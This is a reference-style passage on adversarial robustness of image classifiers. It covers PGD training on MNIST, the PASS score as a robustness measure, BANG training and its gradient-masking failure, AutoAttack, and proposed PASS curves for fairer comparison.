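The robust network trained by Mądry and colleagues learned a simple defence that suits MNIST unusually well. It used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single nonzero weight. Each filter, combined with the rectified linear unit that follows, sets every pixel below a certain brightness to zero. This removes grey speckle on the black background, which is the part of an FGS perturbation that lowers PASS most. The filters were not enough alone, since PGD still fooled a network with similar hand-built features on every test digit.

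*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) argues that this defence is little better than turning the digits pure black and white, and reports that the network is still highly vulnerable to changes that are small in L2 norm or alter few pixels. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017), PGD training also failed when the perturbation limit was raised above 0.3, where the distortion is plainly visible.

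PGD training is still the usual starting point for research on robust classifiers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares its new method with PGD training and with two variants, TRADES and MART, which train on clean and altered images together. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, treats the min-max problem as the foundation of the field. It cites a benchmark that tested 16 defended models against nine attack types at up to 20 strengths. Accuracy under the worst of these attacks was below random guessing.

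Most current work uses photographs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined all 186 robust models on RobustBench, which has no MNIST ranking. The best of these on CIFAR-10, under an L∞ limit of 8 grey levels, correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked ones. The wider of the two CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of those altered by a weaker attack.

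In 2014 and 2016, adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits, but the robust models that Bunzel examined usually lose accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10 with the L∞ limit, their accuracy averages 7.6 percentage points below that of normally trained networks of the same or a similar design. The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lost only 0.4 points.

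## Can the score show that one network is more robust than another?

Rozsa and colleagues also proposed PASS as a way to compare the robustness of networks trained in different ways. In *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, they reasoned that if an attack has to change images more to fool one network than another, the first network is more robust. They therefore took higher L2 and L∞ norms and lower PASS scores as signs of robustness.

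A high PASS counts in favour of the attack and against the network, because the attack succeeded with little visible change. A low PASS is harder to interpret, because the network may be robust, or the attack may have followed a poor direction and missed a misclassified image much closer to the original.

### Eight networks on ImageNet

Rozsa and colleagues applied this reasoning to eight networks that classify photographs. They chose 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 1,000 classes, that all eight networks classified correctly, and attacked each one with FGS, FGV and HC1. The more accurate networks generally needed larger perturbations, which also lowered PASS, so the researchers concluded that more accurate networks are more robust. Their FGV versions of one photograph of a tiger shark illustrate the trend:

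| Network | Error on ImageNet | L∞ (grey levels) | L2 | PASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 31.6% | 1 | 15.8 | 0.9999 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.1% | 3 | 60.9 | 0.9998 |
| ResNet-50 | 27.1% | 5 | 111.4 | 0.9992 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.1% | 9 | 165.9 | 0.9985 |

PASS adds little information beyond the norms here. For one image and one type of attack, a larger step almost always lowers PASS, so all three measures put the networks in the same order. The L2 norm differs by a factor of ten between the first and last rows, while PASS changes only in the third decimal place. ResNet-152 is robust only compared with the other networks, since the change that fools it is still invisible.

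The conclusion that more accurate networks are more robust is less certain than the ranking. The eight networks come from four families, and their accuracy rises with depth and varies with design, so any of these could explain the trend. The photographs came from the training set, where a network that fits its training data closely may score the correct class unusually far above the others. Networks trained specifically for robustness also break the pattern, because they are usually less accurate than ordinary ones.

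One strength of the comparison is that the HC1 averages cover almost the same images for all eight networks, because each network was tested on the same photographs and HC1 fooled it on nearly all of them. The same group's MNIST experiments with a new training method did not ensure this overlap.

### How BANG changes training

Rozsa and colleagues designed Batch Adjusted Network Gradients (BANG) to correct what they call evolutionary stalling. Once a network classifies a training digit correctly, the digit's loss and gradient are small, so it hardly affects the weights any more. The digit may then remain close to the decision boundary, where a small change can make the network misclassify it.

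BANG enlarges the small gradients so that digits the network has already learned keep shaping it. For each layer, it finds the longest gradient in the batch of 64 digits, with length G, and multiplies the gradient of a digit with length g by

(G / g)ᵖ, where p = k(1 − g / G)

The setting k controls how strongly BANG evens out the gradients. (The paper calls it ε, but it has nothing to do with the FGS step size.) With k at 0.84, the formula gives these results:

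| Gradient length, as a share of the longest | Multiplier | Share after BANG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 46 | 0.46 |
| 0.0001 | 2,290 | 0.23 |

With BANG, a digit that would have had one ten-thousandth of the hardest digit's influence has almost a quarter of it. BANG uses no adversarial images and adds negligible computation.

Rozsa and colleagues trained 169 LeNets, each with a different combination of k and a second setting that scales the learning rate. They published detailed results for six of these BANG networks, B0 to B5, and for two ordinary networks. The table shows all six BANG networks and the first ordinary network, R0, in order of how often FGS succeeded. Each success rate is a share of only those test digits that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

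| Network | Test accuracy | FGS success rate | PASS of FGS digits | HC1 success rate | PASS of HC1 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 (ordinary) | 99.16% | 90.33% | 0.407 | 99.53% | 0.754 |
| B5 | 99.32% | 4.45% | 0.677 | 98.95% | 0.638 |
| B3 | 99.25% | 3.86% | 0.676 | 94.73% | 0.571 |
| B0 | 99.16% | 3.51% | 0.681 | 95.13% | 0.536 |
| B2 | 99.31% | 2.13% | 0.758 | 94.56% | 0.513 |
| B1 | 99.22% | 1.68% | 0.764 | 94.19% | 0.488 |
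| B4 | 99.11% | 1.52% | 0.822 | 97.68% | 0.467 |

The measures conflict most on B4. It has the lowest FGS success rate in the table, so it looks the most robust. But its FGS digits have the highest PASS, which by the reasoning of Rozsa and colleagues makes it the least robust. Its HC1 digits have the lowest PASS, which by the same reasoning makes it the most robust, even though HC1 fooled it on nearly every digit.

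### An average over 150 digits

The average PASS for FGS covers only the digits on which the attack succeeded, and R0 has far more of these than B4. R0 classified 9,916 test digits correctly, and FGS made it misclassify 90.33% of them, or about 8,960. B4 classified 9,911 correctly, and FGS made it misclassify 1.52%, or about 150. B4's average of 0.822 therefore leaves out the other 9,760 or so digits.

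Those 150 are unlikely to be typical. Rozsa and colleagues found that almost every failure came from a gradient that was zero at every pixel. FGS could therefore succeed mainly on digits that the network classified with less than full confidence, and such digits tend to lie near a decision boundary. The average step that fooled B4 was 4.2 grey levels, compared with 40.5 for R0.

This selection alone could account for most of the rise from R0's overall average of 0.407 to 0.822. By a rough calculation, if R0's scores follow a bell curve, its 150 highest-scoring FGS digits would average about 0.68. The BANG networks show the same pattern, since apart from one near tie, those on which FGS fooled fewer digits had a higher average PASS.

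The success rate of 1.52% is misleading in the opposite direction. HC1 fooled B4 on about 9,680 digits, so FGS failed on at least 9,530 digits for which a misclassified version existed. For these digits, the FGS result reflects a weakness in the attack.

BANG probably caused the zero gradients by making the network overconfident. The gradient of a correctly classified digit still pushes the correct class's score further above the others, and BANG amplifies that push long after it would have faded in ordinary training. Rozsa and colleagues noticed that BANG networks became very confident, even about their mistakes, and added the dropout layer partly to reduce this. They did not publish the class scores, which would show whether overconfidence explains all the zero gradients. They could have tested this easily by dividing the scores by a constant before softmax, as Croce and Hein did with a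 CIFAR-10 network.

B4 may still be somewhat more robust than R0. HC1, which avoids the softmax rounding, needed changes with an average L∞ norm of 203.5 grey levels on B4, compared with 122.6 on R0. But a search in more than one direction might find much smaller changes for either network.

Tests with random noise also favour BANG. Rozsa and colleagues took 1,000 test digits and added noise to each one 1,000 times. With a standard deviation of 100 grey levels, the noise changed R0's answer in about 20% of cases and B1's in about 3%. This result doesn't depend on gradients. But resistance to random noise is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker, as Szegedy and colleagues showed with their networks.

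### Gradient masking

Researchers call this failure gradient masking. The network still makes mistakes near the original image, but its gradient doesn't help an attacker find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. Seven owed their apparent robustness to masked gradients. New attacks designed to get around the masking defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

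Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network's internals works better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger limit on the change does not raise the success rate.

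B4 clearly shows the third sign. The FGS search failed on 98.5% of the digits, even though it could take steps of up to 255 grey levels. The ordinary LeNet shows the sign more mildly, with failures on about 10%.

B1 also seems to show the fourth sign. FGS fooled it on 1.68% of the digits, but if about 3% of the random distortions changed its answer, then random sampling could find a misclassified version of at least 3% of the digits in the noise test. Those digits should have been harder to disturb than average, because the test used only digits that both networks had classified correctly throughout training.

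Adversarial training can also leave a network with a gradient that is not zero but is less useful to an attacker than another network's gradient. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) trained several MNIST networks on FGS digits with a step of 0.3. FGS then fooled one of these networks only 3.7% of the time. The rate rose to 17.1% when the attack took a small random step before computing the gradient, and to 29.3% when the FGS digits were made for a different, undefended network.

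Masking can occur without an unusual training method. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to tell filled bubbles from empty ones in small greyscale images of ballots, an even easier task than reading digits. They then checked the gradient at the first step of PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. It was zero for all 500 filled bubbles on a small convolutional network and for all 1,000 images on a larger one. The networks gave these images a probability that rounded to 1, and the researchers traced the zeros to the limited precision of the arithmetic.

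In 2016, zero gradients blocked FGS on nearly a tenth of the digits for R0, an ordinary LeNet. Mahmood and colleagues believed that all earlier examples of gradient masking came from defences, but this result suggests otherwise.

### What a robustness test needs now

The usual remedy for overconfidence is to attack a different loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed the difference of logits ratio, where logits are the class scores before softmax. For a correctly classified image, it is

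−(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For the earlier 9, which scored 6 for "nine", 4 for "four" and 0 for the rest, the ratio is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 0), or −0.33. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged, but it reduces both the ordinary loss, which was 0.14, and its gradient to zero. An attack that uses the ratio therefore still has a gradient to follow when the network is extremely confident.

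Croce and Hein used this loss in AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one with the ordinary loss and one with the ratio. The third is FAB, and the fourth is Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of the four fools the network. For 48 of the 49 defended networks tested, AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the accuracy under attack reported in the original publications. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks.

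Nine of those networks classified MNIST digits, and attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.3. One network had a reported accuracy of 64.25% under attack, but PGD with the ordinary loss reduced it to 30.5%, and Square Attack to zero. The accuracy of the network that Wong and colleagues had trained with randomly started FGS steps fell from 88.77% to 82.93%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues did better, at 88.50%.

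Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so this result is the second of the warning signs, though the margin was only a few percentage points on most of the networks. Networks that set faint pixels to zero could produce this result, because small changes to those pixels don't affect the output, so the gradient for those pixels is zero.

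None of these checks can prove that a network is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objected that researchers had begun to treat the five warning signs as a sufficient test, even though a network can have masked gradients and show none of them. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. *Auto-ART* describes reliable evaluation as still contested and cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established training method, can mask gradients with some batch sizes and learning rates.

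Recent guidance mostly agrees on what goes wrong in robustness evaluations. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists masked gradients, badly chosen attack settings and too narrow a range of attacks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also warns that accuracy under attack is very sensitive to how the attack is set up. The choice of software library can also change the result. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that one iterative attack scored 90.9% on their measure of optimality in one library and 26% in another.

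The original BANG experiments do not meet this standard because they used two attacks, each with one direction per digit, and neither attack recomputed its gradient along the way.

### A curve in place of an average

Cinà and colleagues define an attack's success rate as a share of all the test images, and recommend plotting results for every size of change. The same approach would work for PASS. The measure described here is this reference's own inference from their guidance, and none of the PASS papers uses it:

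1. Attack every test digit with several methods, including at least one that doesn't use gradients.
2. For each digit, keep the misclassified version with the highest PASS. If no attack succeeds, record a failure.
3. For each threshold τ, report the share of all the test digits that have a misclassified version with a PASS of at least τ.

A failed attack stays in the total and counts as "not fooled" at every threshold. The network with the lower curve is more robust. If the curves cross, which network is more robust depends on how much visible change is acceptable. Ordinary test errors should appear separately because they involve no attack.

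The published averages allow a rough reconstruction for R0 and B4, assuming the PASS scores of successful attacks follow a bell curve. The reconstruction covers the digits each network classified correctly, about 99% of the test set.

| Threshold (τ) | R0, FGS | B4, FGS | R0, HC1 | B4, HC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1.5% | 99.5% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 48% | 1.5% | 99% | 62% |
| 0.6 | 3% | 1.5% | 91% | 23% |
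| 0.7 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 68% | 11% |
| 0.9 | Almost none | 0.4% | 10% | 1% |

The high average of 0.822 for B4's FGS digits no longer dominates the comparison, because it covers so few digits. HC1 fooled B4 less often than it fooled R0 at every threshold. At 0.7, it fooled B4 on about 11% of the digits and R0 on about 68%.

The area under each curve equals the average PASS when every failure scores 0. For FGS it is 0.37 on R0 and 0.01 on B4, and for HC1 it is 0.75 on R0 and 0.46 on B4. Counting the failures is not enough to measure robustness, since the FGS figure would make B4 look almost invulnerable. Keeping the better result from the two attacks puts B4 at 0.46 or slightly higher.

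These curves show only how many digits two simple attacks made each network misclassify. A stronger attack could raise either curve, and it might raise B4's more, because B4 has known gradient problems. The curves also share the faults of PASS, including its heavy penalty for faint noise on black. That matters less when both networks are tested on the same digits with the same attacks, but it could favour a network that is vulnerable mainly to changes in the background.

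### Rounding pixels to black or white

MNIST has another drawback as a test of robustness, because a very simple defence works well on it. In an average digit, more than 80% of the pixels are pure black or pure white, and only 6% have values between 0.2 and 0.8. Tramèr and colleagues rounded every pixel to black or white before passing the image to an ordinary convolutional network. A change of up to 0.3 can't push a black pixel past the halfway point, so rounding turns it black again. Only the pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can end up with a different value after rounding, which is at most about 47 pixels in an average digit.

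With this rounding and no adversarial training, the network misclassified at most 11.4% of the digits under a repeated FGS attack with a limit of 0.3. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues has an error of 11.5% under AutoAttack. The attacks differ, so the comparison is only approximate, but rounding protected about as well as a training method that takes far more computation.

Changing 47 pixels would be more than enough to fool a network if the attacker could choose which ones. JSMA needed to change only about 5% of the pixels, or 38, on the digits that Sharif and colleagues used. Rounding works because it limits the attacker to the grey pixels. Most of these lie along the edges of the strokes, where flipping a pixel makes a line slightly thicker or thinner.

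PASS would probably rate a rounding network as very robust, because an FGS step would have to reach about 128 grey levels to change a single black pixel, and a digit with that much noise would score very low. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this protection is narrow by rotating the digits by 20 degrees before the same attack. Accuracy fell to 65% on both the rounding network and the network of Mądry and colleagues, although both had classified more than 95% of the rotated digits correctly before the attack. Flipping five random pixels as well brought both below 50%. A PASS curve built only from FGS and hot/cold digits would miss this weakness, because neither method moves the digit.
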